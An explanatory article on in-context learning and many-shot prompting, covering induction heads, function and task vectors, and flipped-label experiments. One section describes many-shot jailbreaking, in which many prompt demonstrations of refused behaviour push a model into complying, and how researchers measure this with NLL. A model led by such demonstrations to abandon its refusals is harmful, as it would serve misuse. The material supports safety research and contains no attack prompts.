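# In-Context Learning, Model Size and the Risks of Many-Shot Prompting

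## What are in-context learning and many-shot prompting?

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour caused by examples in its prompt, without any change to the model itself. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and the prompt is the text it starts from. If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends on another English word, a capable model will continue with the French for that word, even without being told to translate. Each example, an input paired with its answer, is called a demonstration or shot. Many-shot prompting uses dozens or hundreds of demonstrations, or more.

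The ability drew wide attention with GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It has obvious uses, but it also lets whoever writes the prompt change what a model does after training, possibly in ways the developers would not want.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "National" with a space in front of it and "National" without one are two different tokens, as Şahin, Feucht and colleagues point out in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once, so all the demonstrations in a prompt have to fit inside it.

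The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that at each position a head computes how much weight to put on that position and every earlier one, gathers information from them according to those weights, and writes the result to the current position. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 heads in every layer, more than 9,000 in all. Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that transforms the vector at each position separately.

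Heads and MLPs do not replace the vector. They add to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the vector at the last token after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector from the layer before, $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head number $j$. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a communication channel that all the components share: each one reads from it and adds its own result. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token that could come next. Because each contribution is a separate term in a sum, a researcher can remove one, or add one from somewhere else, and watch what happens to the prediction.

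### Learning without training

The older way to adapt a model to a task is fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on examples of the task. This produces a different model because it adjusts the weights, the stored numbers that determine what the model computes. Brown and colleagues report that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Demonstrations in a prompt alter only the activations, the vectors the model computes while it processes that prompt, so the old behaviour returns when the demonstrations are removed.

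Brown and colleagues compared zero-shot prompts (an instruction and no demonstrations), one-shot prompts (one demonstration) and few-shot prompts (as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100). On TriviaQA, a test of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with the few-shot prompt. The demonstrations presumably showed the model what sort of answer was expected, since they can hardly have supplied the missing facts. The paper leaves open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one that it met in training, so the term "in-context learning" should not be taken as evidence that the model learns a new task.

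Some researchers use the term more broadly. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use it for any improvement in a model's predictions as a text gets longer. They measure this by comparing the model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. This measure doesn't require demonstrations, and it can be misleading about the narrower ability.

### Copying and inferring a rule

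Suppose a story introduces Ada Lovelace on its first page, and the word "Ada" appears again some pages later. A model can continue with "Lovelace" by finding the earlier "Ada" and repeating what came after it. Induction heads are attention heads that do this kind of lookup.

Suppose a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", and ends on "fast". The right continuation is "slow", which appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model can't copy it. The model has to infer from the pairs that the task is to give opposites, then apply that rule to a new word. This is abstract in-context learning. Şahin and colleagues call such tasks "abstractive", and tasks whose answer is already in the prompt "extractive". Todd and colleagues used opposites as one of their test tasks when they found that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector.

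Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads, which can match similar items as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning. On this view, rule inference could be a looser kind of copying. They noted that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Şahin and colleagues directly tested the link between copying and in-context learning by training two models of one billion parameters (weights) on the same text. For one model, they excluded from the training signal every token that completed a two-token sequence already seen earlier in the passage. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens and removed most of the training pressure to learn copying.

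The altered model was much worse at copying. The researchers gave the models random sequences of tokens that began to repeat, and after 5,000 training steps the ordinary model continued them correctly 93.7% of the time, against 13.3% for the altered one. A control model, for which they excluded the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5%, so the loss of training signal alone did not cause the drop. The altered model was still nearly as good at inferring rules. Across 34 abstract tasks with five demonstrations each, the ordinary model finished training with 20.6% accuracy and the altered model with 19.5%. When the researchers made sure that the right answer never appeared among the demonstrations, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. These are small models that fail at most of the tasks, and the main comparison rests on one training run for each, but the results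 are still good evidence that a model can learn to infer rules without much skill at copying. The broad measure of in-context learning got worse over the altered model's training, which suggests that this measure mostly tracks copying.

The other common way to find out what a behaviour depends on is ablation, which means disabling a part of the model, for example by setting its output to zero or to an average value, and seeing what the model can no longer do. Disabling any part may do some harm, so the result needs a baseline. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) switched off the strongest induction head in several small open models and compared the loss of copying with the loss from switching off each of 24 random heads. In three models the induction head clearly mattered more than a random one, but in the GPT-2 family the effect was weak or absent. Switching off the MLP in the same layer did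 as much damage or more. An ablation can therefore show that a component contributes to a behaviour without showing that the behaviour is located there.

### From ten demonstrations to thousands

For the first few years, small context windows limited how many demonstrations a prompt could hold. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens. At the start of 2023, a typical window was still about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). A little over a year later, some models accepted a million or more. Windows of that size are now common. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists one million tokens for that model, released in September 2026. A million tokens is about eight average-length English novels, according to Google's developer guide *Long context*.

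A larger context window can hold more demonstrations. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) uses five classification datasets in which the average demonstration is between 20 and 28 tokens long. GPT-3's window would hold about 80 demonstrations of 25 tokens each, and a million-token window would hold about 40,000.

The extra demonstrations often help. One of these datasets asks a model to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories, such as a lost or stolen card, so ten demonstrations cannot cover every category. Bertsch and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with a window of 80,000 tokens. Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised its accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points across the five datasets, and performance was still improving past 2,000. With small amounts of data, many-shot prompting generally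 did better than a popular form of fine-tuning that requires little computation. Full fine-tuning on far more examples than fit in a window usually did best, and each later query then takes less computation because the model does not have to process thousands of demonstrations every time.

Many-shot prompting therefore suits people who have hundreds of examples but don't want to train a model. Another use is translating into languages with little written material. Google gave a Gemini model a prompt containing a grammar book, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers. Google reports that the model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

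Adding more demonstrations does not always improve results, however. When Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 a task with 151 categories, accuracy levelled off fairly early, and part of the gain came from the models no longer answering with categories that did not exist. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best result did not come from the largest number of demonstrations. The effect of a long prompt also depends on the task. *AdapShot* (2026) reports a finding by Zou and colleagues that models can handle 64,000 tokens of demonstrations when a task mainly requires them to find similar examples, but some get worse at 16,000 when it requires them to draw on all the examples together.

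### Post-training, refusal and many-shot jailbreaking

After pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in two steps, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains for non-specialists. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. In the second, they train it to give responses that people prefer, often by reinforcement learning, in which a separate model trained on human rankings scores the answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open model of that name, describes the same two steps and includes helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty among the criteria for the second.

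At this stage, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, using a fixed format in which special markers separate the user's messages from the assistant's. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training refusal into models of eight or nine billion parameters. They found that the choice of method changed how the models computed a refusal internally, and they warn against treating any current method as a reliable defence.

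Models can still learn in context after post-training, and they need to if users are to teach them their own tasks. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this by using many-shot prompting to demonstrate behaviour that developers trained the model to refuse. With enough demonstrations, the model may comply with a request that it would otherwise decline. Anthropic tested up to 256 demonstrations and found that a handful did not stop models from refusing, but large numbers could. The demonstrations usually do not answer the final request, so the model has to apply a pattern of behaviour to a new case instead of repeating an earlier reply. This looks more like inferring a rule than copying a name.

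### Measuring answers that almost never appear

The natural way to measure such an effect is to sample answers and count the harmful ones. For rare behaviour this works badly. Researchers therefore also look at the probability that the model gives to a particular answer, and report it as a negative log-likelihood (NLL):

$$\text{NLL} = -\ln p$$

A lower NLL means a more likely answer. A probability of 1 gives an NLL of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. When an answer has several tokens, their probabilities multiply and their NLLs add up. For example, 20 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a total NLL of about 13.9, which is a probability of about one in a million.

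Suppose that a set of demonstrations raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Someone who samples 100 answers before and 100 after will almost certainly see no harmful answers, and may conclude that the demonstrations did nothing. But the NLL falls from 13.8 to 9.2. Anil, Durmus and colleagues therefore rely on NLL in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the research paper behind Anthropic's article, to follow the effect from the first few demonstrations onwards. This allowed them to fit a power law to the results.

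NLL has its own weakness, because it concerns one stated answer and a model could comply in quite different words. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, treat NLL as a proxy and also use other models to judge the answers their model writes. They average the NLL over the tokens of an answer, whereas Anil and colleagues define it for the whole answer, so the raw numbers in the two papers are not comparable.

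### Model size

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that few-shot performance rose faster with size than zero-shot performance did. Larger models gained more from the same demonstrations on most tasks, if not all. If this also holds for harmful demonstrations, larger models may learn bad behaviour faster. But Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that a preference for harmless over harmful tasks is small or near zero before post-training, emerges during it, and is stronger in larger models. A larger model could therefore be both better at learning from bad examples and more resistant to them, and it is not obvious in advance which effect would be stronger.

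## How does a model represent a task it has only seen in examples?

A prompt made of demonstrations contains inputs and answers but no description of the task. If a model still handles a new input correctly, its activations must contain something that distinguishes one task, such as finding opposites, from another, such as translating into French. Copying by induction heads can explain only part of this. A better candidate explanation is a vector that represents the task, which researchers can extract from the model's activations on one prompt and insert into its activations on another.

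### What an induction head does

Take a prompt of four tokens: "blue", "lamp", "near", "blue". A model with induction heads will probably continue with "lamp". Olsson and colleagues traced this behaviour to two attention heads that work one after the other:

1. At the second position, a head in an early layer copies information from the position before it. The vector for "lamp" now also records that "blue" preceded it.
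2. At the fourth position, the current token is "blue". The induction head, in a later layer, compares this with what each earlier vector records about the token before it. The match is at "lamp".
3. The induction head puts most of its attention weight on "lamp" and adds information about that token to the vector at the fourth position. This raises the probability of "lamp" as the next token.

The meaning of the tokens plays no part, so the mechanism works on nonsense too. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use nonsense to find induction heads. They give a model 50 random tokens, $r_1$ to $r_{50}$, followed by the same 50 again, $r'_1$ to $r'_{50}$, and compute an induction score for each head:

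$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

Here $a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$ is the head's attention weight from the second occurrence of $r_i$ to the token that followed its first occurrence. The score is an average over 1,000 random sequences, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

This mechanism goes wrong on the earlier example of opposites, "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →". The last token is an arrow, and the earlier arrows precede "cold" and "short", so an induction head raises the probability of those two words. Matching on "fast" does not help because the word does not appear earlier in the prompt. Copying might help indirectly, perhaps by making adjectives more likely, but the model has to produce "slow", which is not in the prompt, from what it learned in training.

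### Extracting a function vector

In October 2023 two groups independently reported that a model condenses its demonstrations into a vector that can set off the same task elsewhere. Todd and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry this information. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate a task $t$, keep those it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token.
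2. Make other prompts for the same task and shuffle the answers, so that "hot" might go with "short" and "tall" with "cold".
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from the first step.
4. Record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
5. Repeat this for every head, pick the heads with the largest average effect, and add up their average outputs for the task.

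The shuffled prompts contain the same words in the same format as the good ones. Only the link between inputs and answers is missing, so a head that restores the correct answer must be supplying information about that link. The effect of one head on one shuffled prompt, which Yin and Steinhardt call its FV score, is

$$S_{FV}(a \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

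where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar a^{\,t}$ is the head's average output on good prompts for the task, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer $y$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "slow" a probability of 0.05 after a shuffled prompt, and 0.17 once the average output of head A is in place. Head A scores 0.12 on that prompt. On a second shuffled prompt it raises the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.14, which is a score of 0.04, so its mean score is 0.08. Head B changes the same two probabilities to 0.06 and 0.09. Its scores are 0.01 and −0.01, with a mean of zero, so it drops out. If head A and another successful head, C, have average outputs of (2, 0, 1) and (1, 3, −1) on the opposites prompts, the function vector for opposites is their sum:

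$$v_t = (2, 0, 1) + (1, 3, -1) = (3, 3, 0)$$

Real vectors have thousands of entries, and the sum includes more heads in larger models. Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and 100 of the 5,120 heads in the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion. They chose the heads by their average effect across all tasks, so they used the same heads for every task and only the heads' outputs differed. In GPT-J, these heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, and at the last token they attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations.

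The researchers tested a vector by adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on a prompt with no demonstrations. Across six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and English-to-French translation, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% and that of the largest Llama 2 model from 8.2% to 83.8%. On 34 other tasks, GPT-J reached 46.1% and Llama 2 reached 74.2%. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of that ability the vector carries, and GPT-J's vectors lack a good deal of it.

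The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After the words "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the opposites vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Adding a function vector in a late layer had little effect. This suggests that the vector starts a computation that later layers have to carry out, rather than containing the answer itself.

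### Extracting a task vector from a single position

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) used a more direct method in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They gave a model a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and saved the entire residual-stream vector at the last arrow, after one of the middle layers. They then ran the model on only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with the saved one. If the model answers "Yellow", the saved vector must have supplied the task, since the second prompt contains no demonstrations, but it cannot have supplied the answer, since the first prompt did not mention corn.

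Across 18 simple tasks and seven open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the procedure kept around 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with demonstrations, while the models reached only 10–20% with neither demonstrations nor a vector.

Hendel and colleagues also tested whether the vector matters when the demonstrations are still present, by giving one model demonstrations of one task and inserting the vector of another. With demonstrations of "give the next letter" and a vector for "convert to upper case", the model converted to upper case 77% of the time. With demonstrations of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The later layers therefore rely mostly on the vector at the last position, even when the demonstrations are available. This is stronger evidence than the accuracy figures, which only show that a vector can replace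 missing demonstrations.

Both methods produce task vectors in the broad sense, and a "function vector" is the kind that comes from selected heads. Hendel and colleagues copy everything present at one position in one run and overwrite what was there in another, which is simple but does not reveal where the information came from. Todd and colleagues identify the heads that deliver the information and add their output to whatever else the model is computing. Neither paper explains how the model computes the vector from the demonstrations, and nearly all the tasks have one-word answers. There is also no agreed threshold for success. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a vector as successful if it beats the model without demonstrations and comes close to the model with them, but does not define "close".

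The heads that carry function vectors (FVs) are mostly different from induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by FV score with the top 2% by induction score in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the FV heads, especially in the larger models. The two mechanisms are still related. In most models, FV heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and many start out in training as induction heads and later become FV heads. The researchers never saw the reverse. They speculate that copying makes it easier for a model to learn the more abstract FV mechanism. Copying is probably not required, though, since Şahin and colleagues' altered model learned to infer rules nearly as well even though it copied very poorly.

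### When the vector forms, and at which tokens

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model builds up its representation of a task steadily as it reads. They used Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and repeated the main experiments on three Qwen3 models from Alibaba. Their prompts put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer. They extracted vectors from different tokens after 0 to 32 demonstrations and inserted them into prompts without demonstrations.

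The vectors improved with more demonstrations. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, the accuracy a vector restored rose roughly in step with the accuracy of the model when it had the demonstrations in its prompt. But almost all usable vectors came from the colon after "A", the last token before the answer. In the Gemma models, vectors from the "Q", the colon after it, the line break and the "A" restored almost no accuracy on most tasks.

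Information about the task was nevertheless present at all of those tokens. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the task from the activations, and these were almost perfectly accurate at every format token, even though the format is the same for every task. Accuracy stayed high on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, where the classifiers could not simply rely on different tasks using different words. So a model can hold information that identifies the task at a position where that information alone does not make it perform the task. The usable form seems to appear just before the model needs it, fade, and reappear at the next answer.

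### How single demonstrations add up

If the vector summarises the demonstrations, each of them must contribute something. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured these contributions in six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, on ten word-level tasks with 3, 5 or 10 demonstrations. To isolate one demonstration, they blocked the last token's attention to everything except that demonstration and the final input, and recorded the function vector that resulted. They then tried to rebuild the function vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

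$$v \approx w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector from demonstration $i$ alone. The researchers fitted one set of weights for a whole batch of prompts, so each weight depends on the position in the prompt, not the words there. In the main experiments, on the smallest Gemma 2 model, the average cosine similarity between the sum and the real vector was at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction), and the sum explained at least 87.5% of the variance. The sum also had most of the real vector's effect when inserted into a prompt without demonstrations.

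This result was not guaranteed. An attention head's output is a weighted sum by construction, but the weights depend on the whole prompt, so removing the other demonstrations could have changed how the model processes the one that remains.

The weights are also unequal. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which some demonstrations fit more than one task. For example, "let: let" could show either the past tense or plain copying, while "make: made" fits only the past tense. In one experiment, three of the ten demonstrations were unambiguous. When the researchers prevented the demonstrations from exchanging information, these three received 32% of the FV heads' attention to the demonstrations, about what an even split would give. In the intact model, they received 61%. Further experiments showed that this exchange helps mostly by directing attention to the right demonstrations, and less by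 changing the content that the heads collect there.

Additive contributions might also explain why extra demonstrations often help less and less. Once several clear examples have set the direction of the vector, another one mostly repeats information it already contains. Wang and colleagues only suggest this explanation. Their main experiments stop at 10 demonstrations, with a small check at 20 on two tasks, so they provide little evidence about prompts with hundreds.

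### What trained vectors gain over extracted ones

The quality of an extracted vector is limited by the activations it comes from. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, instead trained a vector directly. They froze the model, added the vector to the residual stream on prompts without demonstrations, and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the correct answers as likely as possible.

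On seven datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, a trained vector in the middle layer averaged 83.5% accuracy. Vectors extracted by the methods of Hendel et al. and Todd et al. averaged 37.8% and 37.3%, and ordinary prompting with eight demonstrations averaged slightly under 80%. Trained vectors also worked where extracted ones failed. At the fourth token of the prompt instead of the last, a trained vector still reached 78.4%, compared with less than 3% for the extracted ones. Trained vectors also kept some of their effect in late layers.

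The comparison is not quite fair as a test of how models represent tasks, because training uses labelled data that the eight demonstrations do not contain and finds whatever vector works best, whether or not the model would ever produce it. The results show that a single vector can control a model's behaviour more fully than the 2023 experiments suggested, but not that demonstrations create such a vector. The same caveat applies to a less word-like task in the same paper, in which a trained vector made a model favour short-term rewards more strongly than demonstrations did. Whether vectors formed from demonstrations cause harmful shifts in behaviour is a separate question.

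Trained vectors are useful for studying how the rest of the model uses a task vector. Yang and colleagues found that the vector's effect passes mainly through later attention heads, which transform it and write the result back to the residual stream. When they disabled the 10% of heads that mattered most to this effect, accuracy fell far more than when they disabled a random 10%. A vector added at an early layer usually does not resemble any word related to the task, and later layers gradually turn it towards the words that serve as answers. A vector added at a late layer already points towards those words, and the remaining layers mostly change its length.

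Such a vector encodes, among other things, the set of permitted answers. A vector trained on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, scored between 0% and 1.3% on five unrelated tasks, but 46.2% on RTE, which shares the answers "true" and "false". RTE has only those two answers, so 46.2% is no better than guessing. The vector seems to have transferred the answer words but little of the ability to choose between them. Todd and colleagues had also found that function vectors often encode the answer vocabulary, but that this vocabulary was not enough to rebuild a working vector.

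### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

The two exceptions among Li and colleagues' 14 simple tasks both involve counting, such as counting how many of three words are colours. The Gemma models got much better at these tasks with more demonstrations, but vectors taken after 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of that accuracy. The researchers suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a vector at one position may not capture. That cannot be the whole explanation, because on the Qwen3 models the vectors also recovered less than half of the accuracy for English-to-French translation and for picking the first of five words.

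Tasks with several parts are difficult for a different reason. One such task is to answer "upper, Greece, artists" with an opposite, a capital city and a French translation: "lower, Athens, artistes". A vector from the colon before the answer produces only the first part. The model forms new vectors for later parts at the commas. When Li and colleagues inserted vectors from the matching commas, the six models got the next part right between 20% and 46% of the time, compared with less than 1% when they inserted the colon vector there. The comma vectors didn't help with the parts after that.

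In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason why inserting a task vector should fail for some tasks. They propose that the inserted vector acts like a single demonstration that blends all the original ones. In a simplified model with linear attention, each demonstration pair $(x_i, y_i)$ contributes a term $y_i x_i^\top$ to the model's estimate of the matrix $W$ that turns inputs into answers. One blended demonstration contributes only one such term, so the estimate has rank one and all its outputs lie on a single line.

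Such a matrix can swap a vector only with itself or its negative. Suppose that $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. Both $x$ and $y$ then lie on the line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must give $x$, so $c$ must be 1 or −1.

To test this prediction on a real model, Dong and colleagues combined tasks with their reverse. A prompt might contain "a → A" and "B → b", so that the model has to change each letter to the other case. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama with ten demonstrations:

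| Task | Vector, forward only | Vector, reverse only | Vector, both mixed | Demonstrations, both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| English to Italian | 78% | 74% | 47% | 70% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| Singular to plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| Present tense to past tense | 91% | 96% | 33% | 52% |

The vectors work well for each direction alone but fail when the two are mixed. In the first task, the model produces the right letter but not reliably in the right case. As the theory predicts, the vector still works for plain copying, with 98% accuracy. It also largely works for opposites, which the researchers compare to a change of sign, with 73% accuracy against 83% for the demonstrations. The vector's failure on the mixed past-tense task is less informative because the demonstrations also do poorly there.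 Using more vectors helped only slightly. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama with four demonstrations in the prompt, accuracy on mixed tasks was 67.2% without any inserted vector, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with a separate vector at every arrow.

Information about a task can lie in a small set of directions rather than one fixed direction. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for a subspace, a set of directions within which the activations vary from task to task. They took prompts that demonstrate a factual relation, corrupted them so that the demonstrations no longer agreed on it, and copied part of the activations from the intact prompt into the corrupted one. In Llama 3 8B, copying 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying all the other dimensions restored none. Random subspaces of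 the same size had little effect. Copying from a prompt about a different relation pushed the model's answers towards that relation. A smaller experiment on Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results. Their theory is again about linear regression, and they say that the subspace is not the model's whole mechanism.

The newest of these studies starts from an exact description of what demonstrations do to an attention head. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, write the head's output as

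$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $u'$ is what the output would be if the head ignored the demonstrations, $w$ is the share of attention that it still puts on the rest of the prompt, and $b$ is what it collects from the demonstrations. If a head puts 70% of its attention on the demonstrations, $w$ is 0.3. A fixed task vector can imitate $b$, but it cannot imitate the scaling of $u'$, which depends on the current input. Xiong and colleagues therefore store both $w$ and $b$ for every head, averaged over a set of prompts, and apply them when the model runs without demonstrations. They call this a task operator.

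The comparison used four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with eight demonstrations. Older methods were often nearly as good as demonstrations at converting words to upper case. On reversing a sequence, Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.4% with demonstrations, 6.3% with either kind of extracted vector and 51.6% with the task operator. On removing duplicates from a list, it scored 37.5% with demonstrations, 2.3% with either vector and 28.1% with the operator. Fixed vectors do not always fail, since Qwen3 8B scored 57.0% on removing duplicates with a function vector, against 76.6% with demonstrations. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3 4B scored 74.5% without help, 81.1% with a task vector, 86.2% with the operator and 89.4% with demonstrations.

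Much of the operator's advantage comes from acting at more positions. When the researchers applied it to Qwen3 4B only at the fixed tokens of the prompt format, translation stayed at 67.2%, but reversing fell from 39.1% to 7.8%. For reversing, the demonstrations also change how the model processes the input words and its own answer while writing it, and a vector from the last token before the answer misses these changes.

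As the number of demonstrations grew, the attention left for the rest of the prompt approached zero, and on two tasks, reversing and removing duplicates, the operator's accuracy first rose and then fell. Xiong and colleagues solved this by splitting the demonstrations into groups of eight, extracting an operator from each group and averaging the results. Accuracy then never fell as they added demonstrations, and with 64 demonstrations of removing duplicates it was higher than with all 64 in the prompt. At least on these tasks, averaging over small groups reproduces much of the effect of a long prompt, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the contributions of single demonstrations roughly add up.

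## Do larger models learn more from examples, and by a different mechanism?

Demonstrations usually help larger models more, but a higher score does not show whether a model learned the task from its prompt or recognised one it had learned in pretraining. If a prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", the model gives the same answers either way. To tell the two apart, researchers change the labels so that the demonstrations conflict with the words' ordinary meanings.

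### Flipped labels

The best-known experiment of this kind used models that are now several generations old. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested five model families from OpenAI and Google: GPT-3, InstructGPT, Codex, PaLM and Flan-PaLM. The seven tasks included judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class, or 32 for a task with two possible answers.

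The researchers flipped the labels in a growing share of the demonstrations, until every positive review was labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive". They left out the one task with six classes, and always scored the model's answers against the true labels. With all labels flipped, the average accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The accuracy of small models barely changed and often stayed above 50%.

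A model guessing between two labels would score roughly 50%. A model that ignores the demonstrations keeps its usual score, and one that is merely confused by the conflict drifts towards 50%. To score 22.5%, as text-davinci-002 did, a model must still tell the two classes apart but attach the labels the other way round. Text-davinci-002 gave the demonstrated label about 77.5% of the time, so it had mostly adopted the reversed rule. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%. A score near 50% is harder to interpret, since the model may be guessing or may be following the demonstrations on some inputs and the usual meaning on others.

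These models differed in more than size. The accuracy of the GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, did not fall below chance. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, which were also trained differently. PaLM provides the cleanest comparison because its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data and procedure. The larger PaLM models also followed flipped labels more, and their accuracy fell as low as 31%.

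### Nonsense labels and instruction tuning

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". These words are unrelated to the classes, so a model has to learn from the demonstrations which label goes with which class. Small models lost much more accuracy from this change than large ones, and extra demonstrations helped large models more. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models stayed close to chance and only the largest did clearly better. On easier tasks such as sentiment, even small models often beat chance. Small models can therefore learn arbitrary labels too, although some tasks seem to require a large model.

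With flipped labels, a model has to learn the new rule and also overcome the old one. Flan-PaLM shows that a model can get better at the first without getting better at the second. It is a version of PaLM that has had instruction tuning, a kind of post-training on many tasks phrased as instructions. With nonsense labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 percentage points and almost matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. With flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance, even when every label was wrong. Instruction tuning had made the models better at learning from demonstrations, but it had strengthened their reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings even more. Post-training can thus make a model both better at learning from its prompt and more resistant to demonstrations that contradict its training.

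### Can small models flip their labels?

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that small models cannot learn flipped labels from examples. The study gave eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight demonstrations with flipped labels on eight tasks, and reports a "semantic override rate" of zero in every case. But this rate counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one. The two always differ, so every model would score zero, whatever its size.

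The accuracy figures in the same paper are more informative, and some of them support the opposite conclusion, that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters can sometimes reverse a familiar rule. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B without post-training scored 90.5% with no demonstrations, 83.4% with two whose labels were flipped, 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight. The post-trained version fell only to 47.4%, which fits the Flan-PaLM result. Mistral 7B fell from 93.4% to 37.0% on another set of film reviews.

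However, they often fail to. Of the 40 combinations of a model and a two-label task, 27 stayed above 50% accuracy with eight flipped demonstrations. Size had no consistent effect within this range. The Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters scored 66.9%, 81.6% and 63.0% on SST-2. The prompts also included an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review, which conflicted with the flipped labels, whereas Wei and colleagues used a plain format of inputs and outputs and four times as many demonstrations. Accuracy was still falling at eight demonstrations in many cases, so longer prompts might succeed.

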